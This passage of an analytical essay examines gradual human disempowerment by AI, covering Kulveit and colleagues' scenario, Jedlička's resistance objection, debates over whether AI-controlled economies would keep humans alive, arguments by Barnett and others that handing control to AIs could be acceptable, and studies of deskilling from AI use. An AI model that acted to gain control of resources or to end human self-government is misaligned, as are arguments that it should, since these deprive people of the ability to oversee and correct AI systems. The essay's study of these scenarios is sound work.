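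His complaint is strong because the remedies can weaken together. Suppose voters want a heavy tax on automation, but the companies that would pay it supply most of the government's revenue and can threaten to move abroad. The companies can also afford a long campaign against the tax, and many voters will ask an AI model made by one of them whether the tax is a good idea. This can happen without the companies conspiring, since each is only defending its profits.

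The odds that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together depend heavily on how these systems are connected. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing to protect people's influence. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.3³, or about 3%. If any one failure always causes the others, the probability is 30%. But connections can also help protect people's influence. Norway's democracy protected its citizens' share of the oil money, and that share presumably helps maintain their support for the democracy. Kulveit and colleagues show that changes in one system could reduce people's influence in another, but they don't show that this is inevitable.

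### Comparison with the films

In five of the six stories, one machine rules. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe many AI systems that belong to rival companies and governments, none of which has to seek power. Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) shows how this could begin. He argues that AI agents are capable but unreliable, and that organisations will mostly make them reliable by rebuilding human work around what AI can do. This rebuilding worries him more than a rebellion does. Once a company has rearranged its offices to suit machines, people may no longer fit into them, although nobody meant to exclude anyone.

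The decisions that produce gradual disempowerment are made openly, so there is no secret to uncover like Forthright's order in *WALL-E*. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained the danger to a general audience in October 2026. Most of these decisions are profitable or pleasant for the people who make them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the AI model Claude that might lead users to form distorted beliefs, adopt values that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that people may not see a loss of independence as something to complain about. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky answer. The ratings also concern individuals, not a society's loss of influence.

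People could lose influence through the gradual drift the paper describes, but also through sudden changes more like a film's decisive scene. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine human and machine workers, contains both patterns. If firms mix people and machines, they reduce the human share continuously as AI improves. If each firm uses only people or only machines, a small improvement can wipe out all the human firms in an industry. For example, suppose human firms can make a product for $10 and machine firms for $10.10. The human firms get the customers, but may lose all of them when the machine firms' cost falls to $9.90. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by something much faster, such as a coup. The gradual part would matter because it would leave people too weak to prevent the fast part.

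A company that turned off its AI would lose its customers to a competitor, and a country that did so would fear falling behind its rivals. People might still have the legal right to turn the AI off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a condition in which formal authority persists after effective influence has disappeared. According to Duvenaud, British monarchs ended up in something like this position as important discussions and decisions gradually moved to Parliament and the press. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes clear that dependence alone doesn't have this result. A town depends completely on its waterworks, but it can still replace the managers if it has somebody else to run them.

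### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, written in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both rely heavily on feedback that strengthens a trend and leave out feedback that holds a trend back, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating. As a result, he says, they describe a society that slides towards disaster while its members look on.

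Jedlička thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in film and television writing. Many people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

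He expects more conflict among people than between people and machines. Those whose livelihoods depend on AI, such as employees of AI firms and their suppliers, could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". Those who have lost work or independence could become "anti-AI radicals" and define themselves against the loyalists. Countries would also diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party can impose tight control, so outcomes that vary by country seem to him more likely than a global, permanent loss of influence.

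Writers on AI use "singularity" for the point at which machines begin to improve so fast that society is transformed. The social singularity in Jedlička's title is a break in how society behaves because people expect that point to arrive. It is a little like a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But fear of AI might prevent the feared event, if voters and governments act on it strongly enough to redirect the technology.

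Jedlička's charge of omission is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that people who resist the pressure to replace humans will lose out to those who give in. That argument works for a firm that refuses to use AI, but it is much less convincing for a crowd that blockades a data centre or a party that wins an election by promising to restrict AI, because neither is competing for customers. Jedlička does identify a real gap when he notes that the paper deals with revolution only in passing, by assuming that security forces equipped with AI would keep it in check.

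### What films of revolt get right

If Jedlička is correct, the scholarly scenarios neglect a possibility that *WALL-E* includes, which is that someone objects. The film's captain fights back even though he has been comfortable all his life, and in "The Return of the Archons" an underground was resisting Landru before Kirk's ship arrived. These stories are not evidence that real people would do the same, but they are a fair example of fictional insight because they can prompt a forecaster to ask who would object and what those people could do.

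The older stories are more helpful than the films in showing who would oppose the rebels. In *WALL-E*, no passenger takes AUTO's side, while the villagers in "The Apple" and most of Forster's characters side with the machines that look after them.

Real users have already campaigned to keep an AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, and many users who had become attached to it protested until the company restored it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o campaign, links it to earlier protests against social media companies. Such protests become more likely when a company decides alone, gives users few ways to be heard and has become hard to leave. The campaigners behaved much as Jedlička would predict of people who feel that somebody has taken a choice from them, and they wanted more AI. Duvenaud says this was not disempowerment,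 since people demanded something and got it, but he takes it as a sign that people will campaign for resources to go to AI systems.

The films also put the revolt very late. The *Axiom*'s captain rebels after seven centuries of dependence. By then, the passengers would have almost nothing to bargain with if the ship did not happen to have a manual override.

### Whether resistance would work

Duvenaud offers the best reply to Jedlička, though he was not responding to Jedlička's argument. He expects plenty of resistance and thinks it would make matters worse. Most people today have jobs and families and cannot block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of them had no work and lived on a state income, campaigning for a larger payment would be one of the few ways left to get ahead, and many might become full-time activists. He thinks a state would collapse if it allowed them all to protest as effectively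 as people can now. Even a government that began with good intentions would face pressure to restrict them.

A government would also have less reason to hold back against protesters. In early 2022, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement at the US border drove their lorries to the capital and stayed for weeks, honking. Duvenaud says that when lorries drive themselves, nobody will have one to park outside parliament. The example only partly supports his point, since the government used emergency powers to end that protest while it still needed truckers.

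Wiblin noticed a tension in this reply, since people are supposed to lose power both because they are too weak and because their activism, helped by AI, is too strong. Duvenaud agreed that this was his view. The two claims are compatible if strength can mean either being a nuisance or being able to withhold something the government needs. Striking dockworkers have both kinds. Unemployed protesters can still be a nuisance, but they have no work to withhold, so the government has a motive to silence them and little motive to bargain.

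Wiblin was not fully persuaded, because he doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to take away people's freedoms, especially while the population still had money and wanted to defend its rights. Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and coordinate early enough to avoid it. He also called trustworthy AI advice the biggest reason for hope, since people could ask their own systems how to protect their influence. But knowing about a danger doesn't always help people coordinate, and a government might not allow the public to have AI that was very good at organising protests against it.

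History supports parts of both positions. In Bangladesh in 2024, a student protest about job quotas grew into a demand that the prime minister resign, and she left the country. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) finds that in the final phase repression stopped deterring people and brought more of them out. Researchers call this effect backfire. Unjust violence increases solidarity among the protesters and drives away the government's supporters. This is a serious problem for the assumption that a crackdown would succeed. But backfire partly depends on soldiers, officials and others the government relies on changing their minds. If the government relies on machines instead, losing those people's support may weaken it much less.

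*Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), a simulation based on the Tunisian uprising that began in 2010, is more discouraging. The simulated citizens influence one another through a network, and σ represents conditions that favour revolt, such as a worsening economy or a loss of fear. As σ rises past 1, a large share of citizens suddenly become active and the network between them reorganises. The society then resists returning to its earlier state, and the paper links this to governments that oppress people more harshly after a mass uprising than before. This is only a model, but Jedlička similarly concedes, in discussing AI, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or fix a society's path for good.

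His own precedents, the Luddite and Swing risings, are good evidence that people will resist machines that threaten their living, but poor evidence that resistance succeeds. He accepts that the risings' direct effects were often short-lived. Britain also still needed weavers, labourers and soldiers in enormous numbers at the time, so the risings are even weaker evidence that resistance would succeed in a world where nobody needs the rebels' work.

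Jedlička seems right that a smooth and unopposed decline is improbable, and Duvenaud seems right that opposition would become less effective as people became less necessary. The two views are more compatible than their emphases suggest, because the effect of opposition depends so much on timing. A strike can win lasting rules while companies still need the workers, but the same strike twenty years later might only annoy people. This makes the social singularity Jedlička's strongest idea, since it would come from anticipation, while people still had something to bargain with. A 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, summarised in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, describes a possible obstacle, which is that as people delegate more, their abilities waste away and resistance becomes increasingly impossible.

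### Evidence that would decide between them

Jedlička thinks society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupted, seemingly without warning, as revolutions often do. Ten quiet years are therefore about as likely on his account as on that of Kulveit and colleagues, and would be weak evidence for either. This makes his view rather hard to refute, so it is better to test the steps the two sides disagree on.

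One such step is the claim that governments neglect people they don't need. Researchers could test it by comparing countries before and after a large resource discovery, to see whether governments became less responsive to citizens as taxes on them made up less of government revenue. They would have to look separately at countries that were already strong democracies. If most of those governments stayed responsive, as Norway's did, implicit alignment would matter less than Kulveit and colleagues believe.

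Bargaining power is easier to observe. If automation weakens it, strikes in ports and warehouses should win smaller concessions as the work becomes automated, even when the strikers are just as numerous and determined. Studios accepted the Writers Guild's rules on AI when they could not make television without writers. Another test is whether those rules survive later negotiations as AI gets better at writing scripts.

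The reply to Jedlička also assumes that any country that keeps looking after its citizens will lose out to its rivals. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits what they can spend on welfare. Another participant answered with a mathematical model in which two rival powers both keep spending heavily on it. The number of serious rivals may determine which view fits better. The different paths of Europe, China and the United States will provide some evidence. If restrictions on AI harm competitiveness as much as the argument implies, the places that adopt them should fall behind or give them up.

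Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track such changes. Duvenaud warns that it will be hard to build because it requires defining what a group of people wants and working out what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Counting how often people get their way would miss the problem, since a comfortable population might get its way on nearly everything. The informative cases are those in which the public and the companies or officials with the machines wanted different things.

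## Whether comfort would last and whether it would be enough

People who got their way on nearly everything might not mind having no power, as long as that continued. On the *Axiom*, the ship in *WALL-E*, it continues for almost 700 years. The meals keep coming, and the machines never divert the ship's energy to another use, because the screenwriters needed living passengers for the last act. In reality, somebody or something would have to keep providing for the passengers, and writers on AI disagree about whether that would happen.

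### Why comfort might fail

The long version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is very wealthy.

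Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment if machines bid up the price of land and energy, as in the earlier example of workers whose income stood still. People could also lose access to goods because firms stopped supplying them. Firms maintain the supply chains for food and medicine because people buy these things. If people's spending became a tiny part of the market, firms might stop making resource-intensive goods for them, and those goods would first become expensive and then disappear. Thinking could be very cheap, so people might still have splendid virtual worlds, AI friends and drugs for pleasant moods. Unlike the *Axiom*'s passengers, who get both meals and entertainment, they could still have entertainment after they could no longer get meals.

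Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand or influence. People may be even less secure than the cattle, because a farmer feeds cattle in order to sell them, and people whom nobody needed would lack that protection.

Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that humans would survive for long once AIs controlled most resources, even if no AI ever rebelled or misunderstood an instruction. He compares humans in that position to monkeys, which survive because many humans want them to and have the resources to make that happen. Checks and balances between human governments don't protect monkeys, and he expects that rivalry between AIs wouldn't protect humans either.

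He also distinguishes the point at which people can no longer recover control from the point at which they die. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who guessed in early 2025 that the first might be one to five years away and the second ten to twenty. On those guesses, people would live for five to nineteen years after losing control, and those years could be so pleasant that many people would conclude the warnings had been wrong.

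### The case that people would be cheap to keep

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that current trends are likely to lead to a future in which people are comfortable but powerless. He draws on how people treat animals, where the species in danger today are mostly those that take a lot of resources to preserve, while factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would have no use for people, so it would not have that motive to mistreat them. If its advantage over people were also overwhelming, it could keep them alive and well using almost none of its resources.

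The AI would still have to care a little about people. Nesov compares the concern required to what people would feel for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. He thinks training AI on human writing might plausibly produce that much concern. In the comments he puts extinction at 20%, a future in which humanity gets a large share of the reachable universe at about 2%, and futures warped against people's considered wishes at perhaps 1%. That leaves roughly 77% for permanent disempowerment in decent conditions.

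One commenter answered with an analogy from Yudkowsky. Machines that surrounded the Sun to collect energy would have to leave a gap for Earth, which receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $5 billion fortune is a little over $2, and almost anyone who wrote to a billionaire asking for $2 would get nothing. Nesov replied that a billionaire cannot afford to help everyone in the same position, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. He conceded that the small size of the sacrifice helps the argument only up to a point.

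Another commenter called the arrangement very fragile, since AIs that cared slightly less would use the resources for something else and AIs that cared slightly more would share power. This objection seems weaker, because there is a lot of room between those two levels of caring. An AI willing to give people one part in 2.2 billion of its resources would leave Earth its sunlight. An AI willing to give them a hundredth would be 22 million times as generous and would still hardly be sharing power. The bigger danger is that AIs would give people nothing at all.

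Competition might also put generous companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two AI-run companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it supports people. After 100 years the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after the *Axiom*'s 700 years it is about 600 times as large. But if supporting people reduced the second company's growth by only one part in 2.2 billion, their sizes would differ by less than one part in ten million after 700 years.

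How much competition threatens people therefore depends on how many resources they take up compared with everything else the machines are doing. Their share would be largest at the beginning, when they occupied much of the good land and the machines had not yet expanded beyond Earth. Nesov himself places the remaining risk in the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. The pessimists' argument is strongest for the first decades, which people must get through to reach the distant future, where his argument is strongest.

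Nesov's account of how comfort could last and Mowshowitz's account of how it could fail both depend on conditions that aren't absurd. Nesov's requires AIs to care slightly about humanity, act on that concern early enough, and keep their successors from losing it. In Mowshowitz's, comfort fails only if competition stays fierce while people are still expensive to support and nobody can restrain it.

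Even if Nesov is right, humanity might survive without the people now alive. He allows that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let them all die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve what he calls the future of humanity, but it would not be much like life on the *Axiom*.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is much less worried about these futures, bases his case on law instead of kindness. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* post in January 2025, he pointed out that retired people live on savings and investments without working. He also argued that everyone is helpless against the rest of society, yet most people don't live in fear of it because laws protect them. Another participant asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a law to keep humans out of their habitat.

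The comparison with pensioners is weak because workers who support pensions expect to grow old themselves, while no AI expects to become human. Barnett makes a better, broader point that AIs that trade with one another might want property rights without exceptions, because a rule that let the strong rob humans could also be used against any weaker AI.

### What would be missing

Comfort might not be enough even if it lasted. Russell, discussing Forster's story, called a future without purpose a disaster. He takes a similar view of machines, and would not think it right to make AI systems happy servants if they turned out to have feelings, just as we would object to drugging a person into contented servitude.

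Rousse describes how getting what you want could harm you. He contrasts catering, which satisfies a request, with caring, which sometimes means refusing one because you want the other person to become able to run their own life. A dating app that offers a menu of matches caters to its users but leaves them less room to be struck by someone they would never have selected. An AI that drafts your complaint spares you the work of finding out what you were unhappy about. Rousse thinks people keep the capacity to care only by practising it, so machines that settle every uncertainty would slowly produce people to whom nothing much matters.

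If he is right, the passengers' contentment is poor evidence that they live well, because they have also lost the ability to judge a life. This argument is slightly dangerous, since a critic could use it to dismiss anyone who claims to be happy. Asking people who had lived both ways would be fairer.

Rousse's argument also concerns enfeeblement more than loss of influence. Most people in history had no say in government, and a person in that position can still raise a child, keep a difficult promise or start a choir. Citizens could also keep their votes and still care about nothing. His argument gives people a reason to want demanding lives, but it does not show that they need to control their society.

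Other writers identify different losses. Kulveit and colleagues say humanity would lose enormous potential even if living standards never fell, because it could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. Nesov worries that people with only a tiny share of the universe's matter could never become comparable to the minds in charge. Philip Pettit, a philosopher of republican freedom, holds that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could always stop being kind. His view connects the two questions, since people with no power would depend on continued goodwill even if the comfort never ended.

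### Nozick's machines

The philosopher Robert Nozick tested whether comfort is enough in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a tank in which electrodes give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you believe they are real. If only feelings mattered, you should want to spend your life in the tank. He thought most people would refuse, because they want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with reality.

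Passengers on the *Axiom* eat real food and live among real people, so someone who refuses Nozick's tank has no obvious reason to refuse the ship. A closer comparison is his less famous result machine, which produces in the world any result you would have produced yourself. A government of AIs that did exactly what people would have done would be a kind of result machine. Nozick found such devices disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

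Later experiments have made the refusal look less decisive. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave the original scenario to 79 students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had earlier told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When their real life would be worse, only 3 of 24 chose to leave.

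De Brigard points to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds aversion to risk. Weijers warns that the two groups of students differed, so the reversal may not explain the whole gap. Leaving the machine could also mean leaving everybody you knew there, which is a good reason to stay.

Weijers then tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 55% of respondents thought the stranger should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this fairer version gives no strong evidence either way about whether feelings are all that matter.

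He also found that 34% of those who refused to enter Nozick's tank had rejected one of the thought experiment's assumptions, for example by worrying that the tank might break down. They had been told that it works, but they still considered whether it would. People who say they would hate life on the *Axiom* may likewise be worrying, sensibly, that the food would run out.

Researchers could reverse the question about power in the same way. They could ask people to imagine having grown up in a peaceful, healthy society that AI systems had openly governed for two centuries, and ask whether they would vote to restore human rule if doing so would probably bring some wars and worse hospitals. Someone who would vote against restoring human rule but also objects to handing over control today may be attached mainly to whichever arrangement they already have.

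John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of technology, makes a more constructive case for a life in which people aren't needed in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. He worries more about automation outside work, because if machines make the discoveries and solve the moral problems, they cut the link between what people do and the good that happens.

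He considers whether people could keep up by merging with machines, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which they devote themselves to games and other chosen pursuits. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A chess player's skill and friendships are real even though nothing depends on who wins.

Serious games are a good answer to part of Nozick's worry and part of Rousse's, because they take practice and commitment. The *Axiom*'s passengers would be much better off if they played chess seriously, but they would still have no say over where the ship goes. Danaher's players also depend on someone else to provide for their basic needs.

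### The case for stepping aside

In April 2024, Barnett responded to *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* by complaining that the word "disempowerment" covers very different futures. In one, less than 1% of world income goes to humans, but they have a high standard of living. He called this "OK" and more or less the default result of AI. In another, humans live in lasting poverty and oppression, which he thought would be much worse and less likely. His complaint is fair when someone gives reasons to expect the first future but lets listeners fear the second.

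In his reply to Kulveit, Barnett went further and argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good. Aristocrats lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution, but they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. AIs might also be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, so a future in which they flourish might be better overall even if humans had less power. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would grant AIs some control of the future, much as he would grant it to human children who did not share his exact values.

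This argument shows only that others' gains could outweigh people's losses, not that people would lose nothing. It assumes that AIs have welfare, which nobody knows to be true, and that they would remain peaceful. The aristocrats are also a favorable example, because the people who displaced them needed the same food, air and hospitals. A society that suited the newcomers was therefore very likely to keep the old families alive. Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning.

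*A gentle apocalypse*, an essay posted on the same forum as Nesov's, describes an even more complete departure. Machines provide for everyone, then offer better friendship, adventure and sex than other people can. Each person withdraws into a private paradise where other humans seem tiresome. Having children becomes something people only vaguely mean to do, and humanity dies out happily. The essay suggests that the AI left behind, trained on everybody's wishes, would be humanity's child and would continue humanity about as well as biological children do.

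In this scenario, people live comfortably until humanity goes extinct. Someone who cares only about how lives feel has some difficulty explaining what went wrong.

Commenters doubted that events would go this way. Many people want children, and help with changing nappies might encourage them to have more. An AI can also understand human values in detail without adopting them, so the child might not continue the family's ways. The essay's treatment of consciousness is a deeper problem. Its author, in the discussion, calls the question of whether AI is conscious ill-posed and imagines the machines as statistical models without interests. If they have no interests, there may be nobody to receive the inheritance. Barnett's version is stronger because he thinks someone would be there to benefit.

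### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders at AI companies have since taken up the question of handing over control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Proponents argue, for example, that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that many people in AI safety expect one, but only some of them think it would be good.

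Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the report the same day, but Axios stood by its story. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify taking away people's right to govern themselves.

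Amodei clearly answers the question of value, since he holds that self-government matters even when someone else would decide more efficiently. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly takes much the same position. The employees Mills describes would presumably reply that inefficiency harms people, such as patients who die because a human doctor insisted on making the diagnosis.

The distinction between a task and government is hard to apply. Driving is a task, but so perhaps are setting a speed limit, allocating hospital beds and drafting a budget, which are also part of governing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests a more useful test, which is whether people have permanently lost the means to revise decisions. A city that lets cars drive themselves can ban them next year. By this test, delegating thousands of tasks could be harmless if people can take them back, but delegating even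 one permanently might be too much.

People may not know whether they can take a task back from AI until they try. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5, 10 or 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then not know which decisions they needed to take back.

### Stories as tests of value

A film seems more useful for judging whether a comfortable life would be enough than for judging whether it would last, since it cannot show that AIs would go on feeding people. Nozick wrote in 1989 that asking whether his machine was technologically feasible would miss the point, because he was asking what matters in a life. Someone can likewise judge that life on the *Axiom* would be bad without thinking that anyone will ever live there.

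Many judgements that sound like this also contain a forecast. A viewer who dislikes the *Axiom* because its passengers are lonely is judging loneliness, and to apply that judgement to AI they must also predict that comfort would make people lonely. Russell's view has the same structure, since he could be right that a life without purpose is a disaster even if Danaher is right that people without jobs would find plenty of purpose. Fiction gives more reliable support only to the part of the judgement that doesn't depend on how the facts turn out.

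That part must still be about the right feature of the story, and viewers who laugh at the *Axiom*'s ridiculous passengers may not have formed any opinion about self-government. Weijers warns in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that biases can seriously skew people's judgements without their noticing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that *The Matrix* has this effect on Nozick's tank. The film's machines enslaved humanity after defeating it in a war, while the machines in Nozick's later version come from friendly beings in another galaxy. People who have the film in mind may refuse the tank because they don't want to be exploited. The encyclopedia does not measure this effect, but experiments suggest that small changes to the scenario matter. When researchers replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%.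 Part of that rise may be legitimate, since the pill changes a person's mood without replacing the world around them.

Philosophers also slant their examples. Nozick called the person in his tank "an indeterminate blob", which is close to how Stanton first drew his passengers. John Stuart Mill asked readers to compare a dissatisfied human being with a satisfied pig.

A defender of *WALL-E* could justify the film's ridicule by saying that comfort without power makes people childish and a film should show this. The claim that comfort has this effect is a prediction, so someone who uses the film only to test values cannot assume it.

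The fairer test, in which the passengers are fit and learned but still have no control over the ship, would probably remove most of the disgust. The remaining objection would be closer to the captain's protest that he wants to live rather than survive. Nozick suggested much the same in 1974, when he wrote that we may desire to live, "an active verb", ourselves.

*WALL-E* also biases the choice in the other direction, toward self-government, by hiding its dangers. The captain gives up a ship on which nobody goes hungry for a planet where nobody knows how to farm, and the film shows no one dying in the first winter. If viewers knew that one child in ten would not survive the return, those who would still go home must value control over their own lives very highly, while others might find that they value it less than the film had made them feel.

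## Measured dependence on AI compared with the passengers of WALL-E

In *WALL-E*, the autopilot has flown the ship for centuries when the captain decides to take over, and he succeeds on his first attempt. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why a real operator would probably do worse.

Engineers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the failure requires knowledge and reasoning. People maintain these abilities by doing the job, which the machine now does. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's observation that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has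 had less practice. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a case from 2018. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, and his team followed accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

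Researchers have since tested doctors, students and programmers who use AI. The results are the most direct evidence on whether relying on machines weakens people.

### Experienced doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

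The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study was observational, though, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. Their caseload, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who thought the extra work might explain the fall.

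Other figures in the paper are also reasons for caution. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Much of the fall in the unaided rate came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. It is hard to see why a general effect of AI on skill would differ so much between women and men, and part of the explanation may be that unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average.

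Bainbridge's mechanism, lack of practice, does not explain the result well either. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, the damage might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, because attention can return quickly.

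A later Norwegian trial is consistent with this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
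|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori, a physician at the University of Oslo, worked on both studies.

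The Norwegian trial cannot rule out a small lasting change. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors at that stage are usually improving anyway. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. So far, there is little evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, the Polish one.

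### Students and programmers

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes the deskilling of experts from the problem of people who never acquire a skill. The *Axiom*'s passengers belong to the second group.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how a chatbot affects learning in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. The researchers randomly varied whether students practised with a plain version of GPT-4, a version set up as a tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer, or no AI.

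KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but the extra practice problems students solved seem to have brought no lasting benefit.

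In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked for a similar effect in adults who learn on the job. They recruited 52 programmers and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Scientific American. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

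The widest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. People probably learned by fixing those errors. This is close to Bainbridge's problem, because many companies expect people to check AI-written code, and the programmers who used AI did worst on the questions that test this.

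The sample was small, the session took about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job. The assistant was also a chatbot, GPT-4o, that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when AI agents do the coding with little human involvement. That seems likely, though a programmer whose agent also finds and fixes the errors may need the skill less.

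### Giving up

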